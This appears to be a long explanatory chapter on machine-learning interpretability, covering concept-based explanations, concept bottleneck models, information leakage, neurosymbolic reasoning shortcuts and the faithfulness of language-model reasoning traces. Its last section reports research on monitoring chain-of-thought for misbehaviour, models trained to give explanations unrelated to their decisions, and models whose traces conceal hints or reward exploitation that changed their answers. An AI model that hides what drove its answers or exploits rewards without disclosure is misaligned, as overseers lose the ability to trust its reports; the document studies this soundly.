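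Kim and colleagues tested TCAV in a case where they knew roughly what the right answer was. They trained networks on pictures with captions, some of them wrong, and then removed the captions to see whether each network had relied on the picture or the words. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. When 50 people tried to judge the same thing from saliency maps, they were right only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right.

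TCAV helped explain why a network that graded diabetic eye disease often rated mild cases as moderate. It showed that the network's "mild" grade was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with moderate disease. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the network to give this sign less weight in mild cases. TCAV had identified the problem in her terms, but it gave her no way to pass this advice to the network.

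### Giving advice in the same terms

EXPAND lets people advise a network by naming the objects that matter. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car. A trainer can mark braking as "good" and also point out the stop sign, without knowing how the network represents signs.

EXPAND makes several copies of the scene in which the chosen objects stay sharp and everything else is blurred. It then trains the network to assign each action the same value in the copies as in the original, so the network gradually learns to ignore the blurred parts when choosing what to do.

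In two of five games, EXPAND learned to play almost perfectly with 35 per cent less experience and feedback than methods that used only "good" and "bad" judgements. In Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than the stronger of those methods. A program simulated the human trainer in these tests. People trained the system only on a driving game, for up to 30 minutes. They gave an average of 2,026 judgements when they also selected objects and 2,405 when they did not, so selecting objects took little extra time. The agents learned considerably better from the judgements with objects selected.

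A trainer can use this kind of advice to show which objects matter, but not to explain why they matter or how much weight to give them, which is what the doctor wanted to do. A trainer who forgot to select an important object would also be teaching the network to ignore it.

### Vocabularies from language models

Collecting concepts from people takes time, and some researchers now get them from language models. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) uses a language model to produce 25 visual concepts for each type of image, each two or three words long, and does not allow the name of the thing itself. In *CDE*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a model that handles both images and text to pick out relevant objects from a written description of a task, which is much of what the human trainer did in EXPAND. Their agent learns to reproduce these concepts from what it sees, which directs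 its exploration towards the right objects. The agent tolerated errors in the concepts, and a real robot arm trained this way succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts at a task.

A language model proposes concepts in ordinary words, but they are the ones people usually associate with a subject, and a particular network may rely on others. A list of 25 visual features of moles would probably leave out surgical ink, which misled the melanoma system. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) suggests using sparse autoencoders to propose concepts without relying on these associations. Someone would then have to name what the autoencoder found, which is difficult.

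Language models can also help with the conversation between the user and the system. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), a language model translates the user's question into formal logic, a separate program works out the explanation, and a language model puts it into ordinary language. The reasons therefore come from a program that people can check, although a mistake in translation could still distort the explanation.

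*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for often assuming that the robot knew the user's whole picture of the task, which users can't realistically provide. It instead uses a language model to predict, from the user's question, where that picture differs from the robot's. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a dialogue that corrects both the user's picture and the robot's, since the robot may be the one that lacks information.

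Users may also mean different things by the same word. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method by Soni that sorts users into types, learns which explanations work for each type, and tries to identify a new user's type. The method seems a sensible response to the disagreements about concepts that Marti and colleagues found, but it first needs data from many users.

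### How a correct explanation can mislead

Even if each part of such a system works as intended, the user may draw the wrong conclusion, partly because the samples are limited. If the program had stopped after sample 2 in the table above and the user had supplied no concept for the skull, "on the top platform" would have been the only concept left on the list. The program would then have answered that walking left requires being on the top platform, which is false but fits every state it had tried. A gap in the vocabulary leaves the list empty only if no other concept happens to fit the samples. Sreedharan and colleagues also warn that explanations built from users' own concepts could easily confirm what those users already believe. Their confidence estimate is meant to prevent this, but in the experiments it treated concepts as independent, although many of the students' concepts overlapped.

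Another reason is that the program names only one missing precondition, to keep the explanation short. A loan applicant who was told only about her missed payments might catch up on them, apply again and be refused because of her debts. The first explanation would have been true, but she would have been wrong to assume it was complete.

The explanation is also local, because all the samples come from near the two plans. If a later room contained an amulet that made skulls harmless, the rule about skulls would be wrong there, but a user who had learned it in the first room would have no reason to doubt it.

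The most serious problem is that the explanation describes the task and not necessarily the agent's decision. Walking into the skull fails whatever made the agent jump, and the agent might have learned to jump at that spot without taking the skull into account. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent reasons correctly from its model of the task, and they acknowledge that if it doesn't, the explanation could lead people to place "undeserved trust" in the agent.

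Testing explanations on users would not reveal this. *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) counts an explanation as useful if a listener can infer the model's prediction from it. An explanation can pass that test even if it is wrong about why the model made the prediction. To find out whether the agent jumped because of the skull, we would have to remove the skull and see whether the agent still jumped.

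## What happens when a network must decide through human concepts?

The agent in Montezuma's Revenge may have jumped without taking the skull into account, because nothing forced it to use the concepts in the explanation. A concept bottleneck model is meant to prevent this. One part predicts a list of concepts from the input, and another predicts the answer from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern neural networks. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a radiologist who uses a model to grade arthritis in knee x-rays. If the model mistakes a flaw in the image for a bone spur, she can remove the bone spur from the list and see how the grade changes.

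### How the bottleneck works

A network g predicts a list of concepts c from the input x, and a second model f predicts the answer y from those concepts, so the whole model computes f(g(x)).

Suppose that the lender trains g to read bank statements and score three concepts from 0 to 1. The second part, f, then computes

(2.0 × heavy debts) + (0.5 × missed payment) + (1.5 × unsteady work) − 3.0

and the lender refuses anyone whose result is above zero. For our applicant, g gives scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8, so the result is 0.5 and the lender refuses her. But she has had the same job for years, and g misread her statements because her employer changed its name. A loan officer can replace the 0.8 with 0. The result falls to −0.7, and the lender approves the loan. This also gives her a counterfactual in familiar words: she would have got the loan if the model had not classed her work as unsteady.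 As Koh and colleagues stress, this describes only the model and not the world.

To train such a model, developers need examples labelled with both the right answer and the right concepts. Let L<sub>C</sub> measure the error in the concepts and L<sub>Y</sub> the error in the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training, each of which minimises these errors over all the examples:

- Independent: train g to minimise L<sub>C</sub>(g(x), c), and separately train f on the true concepts to minimise L<sub>Y</sub>(f(c), y).
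- Sequential: train g in the same way, then train f on the concepts g predicts, to minimise L<sub>Y</sub>(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint: train both parts together to minimise L<sub>Y</sub>(f(g(x)), y) + λL<sub>C</sub>(g(x), c).

The number λ sets the weight of concept accuracy in joint training. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and training no longer favors accurate concepts.

### Accuracy and correction

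Koh and colleagues tested the models on about 36,000 knee x-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists had scored, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. For the knee x-rays, the table gives the typical error in the grade, which runs from 0 to 3.

| Model | Error in knee grade | Bird species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 76.0% |
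| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 75.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 80.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 82.5% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the data. This task is a favourable case because radiologists use the same concepts when they assign the grade. On the bird task, the bottleneck models were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary network.

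Using concepts also made the models less likely to be misled by the background of a picture. The researchers pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 63 per cent of the birds wrong, while the bottleneck models got 48 to 50 per cent wrong. A concept such as "black wings" belongs to several species, so it had appeared against several backgrounds in training and was less closely tied to any one of them.

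To simulate a radiologist's corrections, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But when λ was only 0.01, replacing the knee model's concepts with the true ones made its grades slightly less accurate. On birds, corrections improved the independent and sequential models but not the joint one, which had been the most accurate bottleneck without them. A joint model whose second part received probabilities instead of raw scores responded better to corrections, but its uncorrected error rate was 22.4 per cent rather than 19.9. Evidently, some concept scores did not measure exactly the concepts they were named after.

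### Concept layers in language models

Labelling concepts by hand takes a lot of work, so later researchers automated it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a method by Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) in which a language model proposes the concepts. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, then scores how well each concept fits a picture. The labels are only as reliable as these scores, which may not reflect what a particular picture shows.

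Bottlenecks came later to language models. *From Found to Designed* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently begun to treat concepts as part of these models' basic design. *Concept Layers* (2025) presents a method for adding concepts to an existing model. The method converts the model's activations, at any layer, into scores for named concepts. It needs no dataset of labelled concepts and does not reduce the model's performance.

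Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, instead trained a model with concepts from the start. Their company, Guide Labs, built a system that extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. It then used the concepts to label over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. The resulting model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters, 4 per cent of them in the concept layer. This layer sits just before the output, where the model's score for each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions. A user can see which concepts raised the score and can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

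Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Among smaller models, the performance loss from adding the concept layer did not grow with scale, and the match between the concepts and their labels improved.

Even 33,000 concepts do not cover everything in a text, so Steerling-8B also has an unnamed channel for the remainder. Madsen and colleagues found that larger models relied more on the named concepts and less on this channel. But because the channel exists, the named concepts are not a strict bottleneck, so a list of them may leave out some of what determined a word. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) adds that a single concept stage near the output gives only a limited view of how evidence builds up through a model's layers.

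### Hidden information in the scores

A strict bottleneck can also conceal information, because a concept score can take many values that a person would read in the same way. Suppose that the lender has 200 old loan records. Half of the borrowers had heavy debts, and half of those defaulted. Nobody else did. The bank statements show that the defaulters also gambled, but "gambling" is not on the list of concepts. During joint training, g might learn to give these scores for "heavy debts":

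- 0.9 for borrowers with heavy debts who gambled
- 0.8 for borrowers with heavy debts who did not
- 0.1 for everyone else

A loan officer would read both 0.9 and 0.8 as "heavy debts", but the second part of the model can use a cutoff of 0.85 to predict every default correctly. Training encourages this because it greatly reduces the error in the answers, while a score of 0.8 instead of 0.9 adds little to the error in the concepts.

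Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines it using mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks information about the answer if

I(predicted concept; answer) > I(true concept; answer).

In our example, knowing whether a borrower really had heavy debts provides 0.31 bits of information about default, while knowing the score provides 0.81 bits, so 0.5 bits leaked into the score.

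If this model refused a borrower "because of heavy debts", the explanation would be incomplete, since the model approved others with the same debts. Correcting the model would also cause errors. If an officer confirmed that a borrower who scored 0.8 had heavy debts and raised the score to 1, the model would treat the borrower as a gambler and refuse the loan.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would stop this particular leak, but accuracy might fall if the list of concepts is incomplete. For this reason, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that some leakage is useful. That argument is good if the aim is accuracy, but a borrower who wants to contest the decision needs to know about the gambling. Adding gambling to the list would serve both purposes, but somebody would first have to know that it was missing.

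Researchers can measure leakage by comparing predicted concepts with true ones. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage scores of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, a popular variant that represents each concept as a list of numbers. A third design scored 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model uses its concepts.

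### Where the accuracy on birds came from

The bird photographs became the standard test for concept bottlenecks, and researchers usually judged new designs by how many species the designs identified correctly. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this accuracy the concepts could explain by training simple classifiers on the concepts that human annotators had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier identified only 37.5 per cent of the species, while widely used concept models have reported accuracies of over 70 per cent.

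Part of the gap comes from how Koh and colleagues cleaned up the labels. If annotators saw black wings on most crows, every photograph of a crow got the label "black wings", even if its wings were out of sight. These labels agree with the annotators' judgements of individual photographs only about 82 per cent of the time. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the networks matched the cleaned-up labels about 97 per cent of the time. To match them that closely, a network has to recognise the species and predict its typical features, including those not visible in the photograph. Rounding the scores would not help, because the full list of concepts identifies the species.

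Saralajew and colleagues then limited a network to small patches of each picture, which made it harder to recognise the whole bird. The accuracy they could get from its concept scores fell from 72 to 43 per cent, close to the accuracy possible with the annotators' concepts. Even then, the network used the bird's head to predict concepts about its body, wings and tail. When the researchers covered the relevant part of the bird, a concept embedding model's scores barely changed.

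The 37.5 per cent is not a strict limit, because one annotator judged each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and a network may detect fine differences that yes-or-no labels leave out. The criticism also does not apply to the knee x-rays, which radiologists had scored one by one. For the bird photographs, however, it means that high accuracy on both species and concepts is poor evidence that a network used the image of the beak when it reported a curved beak.

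### Passing the symbols to rules

In all these models, the second part learns from data how to combine the concepts. A neurosymbolic system can instead use rules that people have written. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the example of a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network looks at the camera image and gives a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. A common type of system adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that require the car to stop. If we treat the two concepts as independent, these are:

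- Red light and pedestrian: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- Red light only: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- Pedestrian only: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

The total is 0.92, so the car stops. In general, the probability of a decision is the sum of p(c | x) over every combination of concepts c that leads to that decision under the rules.

DeepProbLog, a well-known system of this type, applies the rules whenever it makes a decision, so its decisions never break them. Semantic Loss uses the rules only during training, when it penalises the network for breaking them, so the trained network may still break them on new inputs. Logic Tensor Networks treat truth as a matter of degree. Abductive learning infers the concepts that would best explain the correct decision and trains the network on those.

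Developers often train these systems on correct decisions alone, without labelling any concepts. This saves a lot of work, but the rules often fail to make the network learn what the symbols mean.

### Stopping for the wrong reason

Suppose the car's network learns to label pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians. The car still stops for both. More examples of correct driving would not expose the mistake, because this network and one with the correct labels make the same decision in every possible scene.

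Now an ambulance company buys the network and gives it a new rule for emergencies: ignore red lights, but stop for pedestrians.

| On the road | What the network reports | Ordinary car | Ambulance should | Ambulance does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Goes | Go | Goes |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stops | Go | Stops |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stops | Stop | Goes |
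| Both | Both | Stops | Stop | Stops |

The ordinary car makes no mistakes, but the ambulance drives at a pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues call this kind of error a reasoning shortcut, in which the system reaches correct decisions that comply with the rules but uses symbols with the wrong grounding.

To state the condition exactly, let g now stand for the true concepts in a scene, α(g) for the concepts the network reports and β for the rules that turn concepts into a decision. The network has learned a shortcut if

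β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data,

although α(g) differs from g for at least one combination. This can happen whenever different combinations lead to the same decision.

The car's task has 26 shortcuts. "Neither" is the only combination that lets the car go, so the network must report it correctly. The other three all mean "stop", so the network can report each of them as any of the three and still drive perfectly. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to report them, and all but the correct one are shortcuts. The number grows very quickly as more combinations lead to the same decision. It depends on the rules and not on how a system applies them, so all four kinds of system above share these shortcuts.

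The count assumes that the network can learn any pattern of reports. All 26 shortcuts would disappear if its report of a red light could depend only on whether there was a red light, and its report of a pedestrian only on whether there was a pedestrian. If a task has no shortcuts, and the system adds up probabilities as the car does, a network that fits the decisions perfectly is guaranteed to have learned the right concepts.

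### How often networks learn shortcuts

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) measured how often networks learn a shortcut when one is possible. In one task, models saw pictures of two handwritten digits and learned only from their sum. The training data included every pair of digits. The researchers kept training new models until they had 30 of each kind that were nearly perfect at the task. Shortcuts appeared in 96.7 per cent of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9 per cent of those using Semantic Loss and all of the Logic Tensor Networks. When the researchers made the models process each digit separately, none learned a shortcut.

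Separate processing failed when the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. A network could then swap the even digits for odd ones and still get every sum right. The researchers graded the models with the F1 score, a measure out of 100 that falls with missed cases and false alarms. The models scored between 85.1 and 99.3 on the sums but only 0.1 to 0.3 on the digits, misreading almost all of them.

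The researchers also trained DeepProbLog on real driving scenes, with four possible actions and 21 concepts.

| Training | Score for actions | Score for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Plus a penalty for overusing a few concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Plus concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Plus both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Anyone who chose a system by its actions would have picked one of the first two, whose concepts were the least accurate. Concept labels helped a lot, but even the best score was far from perfect, partly because people had labelled many of the concepts for turning left as absent when they were present.

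These studies cover a few benchmarks, and nobody has a good estimate of how common shortcuts are in deployed systems. Shortcuts matter less if the only aim is a correct decision in familiar conditions, but a company that uses symbols to explain its system's decisions needs the symbols to be correct too.

### The price of correct symbols

Labelling concepts is the most direct remedy, but in the worst case people would have to label every combination, because a flexible network can learn the labelled combinations and still misidentify concepts in the rest. The 21 concepts in the driving task allow about two million combinations, although the rules exclude some. The overview by Marconato and colleagues describes other remedies that need fewer labels.

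| Remedy | What it requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from typical cases | A few labelled examples of each concept | Some concepts have no typical appearance |
| Training on several tasks at once | Correct answers for every task | Some sets of tasks still allow shortcuts |
| Adding rules | An expert, but no labels | Some tasks, such as addition, have no suitable rule to add |
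| Processing objects separately | A way to isolate each object, but no labels | Gaps in the training data still allow shortcuts |
| Reconstructing the input from the concepts | A second network, but no labels | The network can still swap concepts |

Developers could fix the swap in the car by adding a rule that a light is never red and green at once. A network that reported pedestrians as red lights would then break the rule when a pedestrian crossed while the light was green. The fix works only if the training data includes such scenes.

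Combining remedies can help more than using any one of them. With the 16 pairs of digits, DeepProbLog's score for digits was only 0.1 when concept labels were the sole remedy. Adding the penalty for overusing a few concepts raised it to 88.0, and adding reconstruction raised it to 96.2. Semantic Loss reached only 47.2 with the same combination, so developers can't assume that a remedy that works for one system will work as well for another.

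If a shortcut remains, it still helps to know which concepts it affects. A method called bears trains five to ten networks and encourages them to find different solutions. One might classify pedestrians as red lights and another might classify red lights as pedestrians, but both would recognise green lights. Users can see from this disagreement that the first two concepts shouldn't be trusted, and people can then label only those. Users usually can't detect the problem from a single network, because it tends to be just as confident about the concepts it gets wrong.

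Letting the system learn its own rules makes the problem harder. A concept bottleneck trained without concept labels can learn wrong concepts and wrong rules that compensate for each other, and labelling the concepts does not always correct the rules. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler failure. A system sees three digits and learns only that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule every time by reading every digit as zero.

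Their review, which came out of a workshop in October 2026, lists matching symbols to their intended meanings as one of the field's two major challenges, along with the amount of computation required. It describes several partial solutions but no general one. Concept bottlenecks make the intended meanings explicit, but they typically need the concept labels that neurosymbolic systems were supposed to do without.

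### What the explanation covers

Marra and colleagues still regard neurosymbolic systems as interpretable by design, as long as the reasoning is not too complex and the network's symbols have the meanings intended by the people who wrote the rules. A user can then trace a decision back to its symbols and correct any that are wrong. This explanation is faithful to the symbolic reasoning but does not explain how the network produced the symbols, as with the panels of the robots that looked for Danny's keys. Marra and colleagues suggest also explaining the network with methods such as circuit tracing, but these so far leave much of a network's computation unexplained.

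If the car with swapped concepts stops for a pedestrian and reports "red light", its explanation is faithful, because the rule did use that symbol, but wrong, because there is no red light. A passenger who looked at the road could notice the mistake. Leakage is harder to notice, because the stated reason can be true. The borrower who gambled really did have heavy debts, so checking that reason against the bank statements would only confirm it.

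## Does the reasoning that language models write explain their answers?

A language model assessing the borrower who gambled could have mentioned the gambling, because its vocabulary is not limited to a list of concepts chosen in advance. One objection to building symbolic interfaces is that language models may already provide one, since they write in English, a system of symbols that people share. If so, anyone who wants to know why a model gave an answer can read the reasoning it wrote first.

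The reasoning that a language model writes is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and can run to many pages. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) think it could be used to monitor AI systems for signs that they intend to misbehave. They expect monitors to miss some misbehaviour, and they warn that this opportunity may be easily lost. The reasons a model writes can also be false. In the Pando experiment, researchers easily trained copies of a model to explain their decisions with rules that had no effect on those decisions. Nobody deliberately trains ordinary models to do this, so it matters what their training does reward.

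### How training produces a trace

A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, including many worked solutions. Developers then train it further on problems whose answers a program can check. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, describe how this worked for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek:

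1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, each consisting of a trace and an answer.
2. A program checks the answers.
3. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely.

The program does not check the traces. Suppose that the problem is 17 × 24, and two attempts arrive at 408:

- 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, which makes 408.
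- 17 × 20 = 350 and 17 × 4 = 58, which makes 408.

The errors in the second attempt cancel out, so training reinforces both attempts. R1's training divided the reward equally among all the tokens in an attempt, so the wrong number 350 would get as much credit as the right answer. The reward also did not require traces to be readable. An early version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and DeepSeek added training to reduce this.

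Traces nevertheless make models much better at many tasks. A language model produces each token in a separate computation, and *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the trace as a way to carry a process from one computation to the next. Once the model has written 340, it can use that number when it adds 68. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that removing everything except numbers and symbols from traces made little difference to performance. In the same paper, replacing some of the numbers with special tokens that have no meaning in English made models better at multiplying two five-digit numbers, but worse at another task that involved storing larger numbers.

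A reasoning trace can help a model without describing what the model is doing. A knot in a handkerchief can remind its owner to buy milk, but nobody else could learn that from the knot. A trace is more misleading because it looks like an explanation. A model might have memorised that 17 × 24 is 408 and still write out the working, because solutions in its training data include working. The working would be correct and easy to follow, but the model would not have used it to get the answer.

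### The case against reading traces as thoughts

Subbarao Kambhampati was also the lead author of the 2021 paper that proposed symbols as a lingua franca. He and his colleagues now argue that traces do not fill that role, and that researchers should stop calling them "reasoning" or "thinking". They accept that a trace may contain passages people can interpret, but argue that it doesn't have to, and that a passage may sound like human reasoning only because the training data contained similar passages. They expect this resemblance to fade as developers train models more heavily on the correctness of answers.

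DeepSeek's researchers reported an "aha moment" in R1's traces. A person says "aha" because their state of mind has just changed, but Kambhampati and colleagues say that a language model has no such internal state, and that its next computation differs from the last only because the text now contains one more token.

Their position covers only the raw trace, not explanations written afterwards, such as the summaries that some companies show their users in place of the trace. It also leaves out tool calls, in which a model sends a request to another program, because that program must be able to interpret the request. If a lender's model requested our applicant's bank statements, the log would show the request, whatever the trace contained, but not how the statements affected the decision.

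### Training on irrelevant traces

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiments behind this position. R1's traces are too long and ambiguous to check reliably, so the researchers trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, a task whose traces can be checked.

The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A* picks the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance left, then adds that cell's neighbours to its list of places to try. The trace records each operation. A program can replay a model's trace and reject it if, for example, it enters a wall or returns to a cell it has already closed.

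Some models learned from 500,000 mazes, each with the correct path and the correct trace, a record of a search through that maze. Others learned from the same mazes and paths, but each maze came with the trace from a different one. The researchers did this with two types of maze, one without loops and one that could contain them. They also tested the models on cave-like mazes, which none had seen in training.

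| Training mazes | Training traces | Correct paths, same type of maze | Correct paths, cave-like mazes | Valid traces among correct paths, same type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% | – |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| With loops | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% | 81.1% |
| With loops | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% | 0.0% |

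Learning to write a trace raised accuracy from 10 to about 80 per cent, whether or not the trace was related to the maze. A model trained on swapped traces writes a trace that describes a different maze, so reading it would not explain why the model turned left. In a smaller experiment, the researchers swapped only a fraction of the traces. Accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the fraction approached 100 per cent. They infer that consistent traces matter more than correct ones, but they do not know how an irrelevant trace helps.

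Further training that rewarded only correct paths did not reliably improve the traces. For the model trained on correct traces of mazes with loops, the share of correct paths rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. For the corresponding model trained on mazes without loops, the share of valid traces rose by about one percentage point. The length of a trace was also a poor guide to how hard the problem was. Some models wrote extremely long traces for an empty grid with no walls.

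These experiments show that a trace can greatly improve a model's answers even when a reader can learn nothing about the answers from it. They do not show that this happens in commercial models. The researchers made the traces irrelevant by swapping them between problems, which no developer would do. When the training traces were correct, nearly all the correct paths through mazes without loops came with valid traces. This share was lower on harder mazes. In a test with less training data, it fell from 88 per cent on mazes of familiar difficulty to 52 per cent on the hardest.

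Validity, or whether the written steps are correct, is also different from faithfulness, or whether they describe how the model reached its answer. A trace that adds 350 and 58 is invalid but faithful if the model did add those numbers. If the model instead remembered 408 and then wrote out perfect working, its trace is valid but unfaithful. The maze experiments measure validity, so they mainly show that a correct answer does not guarantee a valid trace.

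Kambhampati and colleagues cite similar results from models that had already learned ordinary language. In one study, three of them trained such models to answer questions. The models performed better when trained on incorrect traces paired with correct answers than when trained on correct traces. A related comparison found that the traces people understood best were not the ones that helped models most.

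### Planting a hint

A more direct test of faithfulness is to add information to the prompt that changes a model's answer, then check whether the trace mentions it. Suppose a lender asks a language model to assess our applicant, and the model approves her. The lender then runs it again with a note from the branch manager saying he would refuse her. This time the model refuses, and its trace mentions only her missed payment. Someone reading the trace could not learn from it that the note changed the decision.

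In the best-known tests of this kind, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged it only 25 per cent of the time and R1's 39 per cent. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed trace was not a sign of faithfulness. Chen and colleagues also found that when a model learned in training to exploit hints for reward, its traces mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

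Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions. The hints pointed to a wrong answer, and Young examined the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to it. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for one model to 89.9 per cent for another. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often. The rate also varied widely with the type of hint.

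| What the hint said | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% |

Traces were least likely to mention hints that exert social pressure, such as a professor's opinion. A manager's opinion is similar, so a trace might also omit its influence on the decision about our applicant.

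The percentages depend heavily on the test. Young's result for R1 was 74.8 per cent, nearly double the figure from Chen and colleagues, probably because Young's hints were more explicit and the standard for acknowledging them was looser, though the model may also have changed. Judging the same traces differently raised Young's overall figure from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. The higher figure for R1 therefore does not show that traces became more faithful between the two studies. In both, many traces left out something that had changed the answer.

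Someone who sees only the final answer would learn even less. In a rougher check using a keyword search, Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of traces but only 28.6 per cent of the answers that followed. Major commercial developers do not show their raw traces, according to Kambhampati and colleagues, so an applicant would probably never see the more informative text.

Hints can also reach a model indirectly. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative. Sometimes a summary stated the preference, and sometimes the model had to infer it from emails, notes or browsing history. The information came either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. When an answer followed the preference, the researchers checked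 whether the trace stated a decision to tailor the answer to it, which is a stricter requirement than mentioning the information.

All 15 models stated that decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and also when the information came from a tool instead of a user message. The gap between the two sources ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The 11 models that the researchers tested for comprehension could identify the preference more than 80 per cent of the time, so the models had not simply misunderstood the material. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help. These findings matter for lending, where a model would probably get most of its information from records rather than from a message that spells out what to conclude.

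### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A model's computation involves a huge number of influences, so any readable account must omit most of them. A trace that leaves out the hint may still correctly describe other parts of the process.

To test this, they collected traces that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. If the answer changed, the model must have been using the trace. The answer changed in over 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent in one. They also found that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer by changing what the model writes in the trace. In our example, the manager's note might lead the model to write more about the missed payment, and that text might then lead to the refusal. The missed payment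 would be a real step towards the decision, but the explanation would still leave out the note.

Zaman and Srivastava also had models write many traces for the same question. The chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the professor's hint was close to 90 per cent for one model, but below 50 per cent for the other two. Extra traces hardly raised the chance for hints in attached data or visual markings. The researchers take the improvement as a sign that many of the original traces were only incomplete. They may be right, but a loan applicant gets only one explanation. If it leaves out the manager's opinion, she will contest the wrong thing, as she would if a concept bottleneck had hidden the gambling in its score for debts.

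They are right, however, that a missing hint does not make the whole trace worthless. The hint test detects one omission and gives little evidence about whether the steps in the trace affected the answer.

### When the model needs the trace

The best argument for reading a model's reasoning trace applies to problems the model cannot solve without writing one. If it has to store intermediate results in the text, people may be able to see them there.

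Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied such cases in three models, using problems in mathematics, logic and science. They kept only traces that had substantially improved the model's answer. They cut each trace off after every sentence in turn, made the model answer immediately, and measured its confidence. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. The jump came after 13 to 23 per cent of the trace in one model and after 43 to 68 per cent in another.

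The text before the jump mattered much more than the text after it. The researchers changed some of the numbers in one model's traces on competition mathematics problems and checked whether its answer stayed the same.

| Numbers altered | Answer unchanged, altered before the jump | Answer unchanged, altered after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

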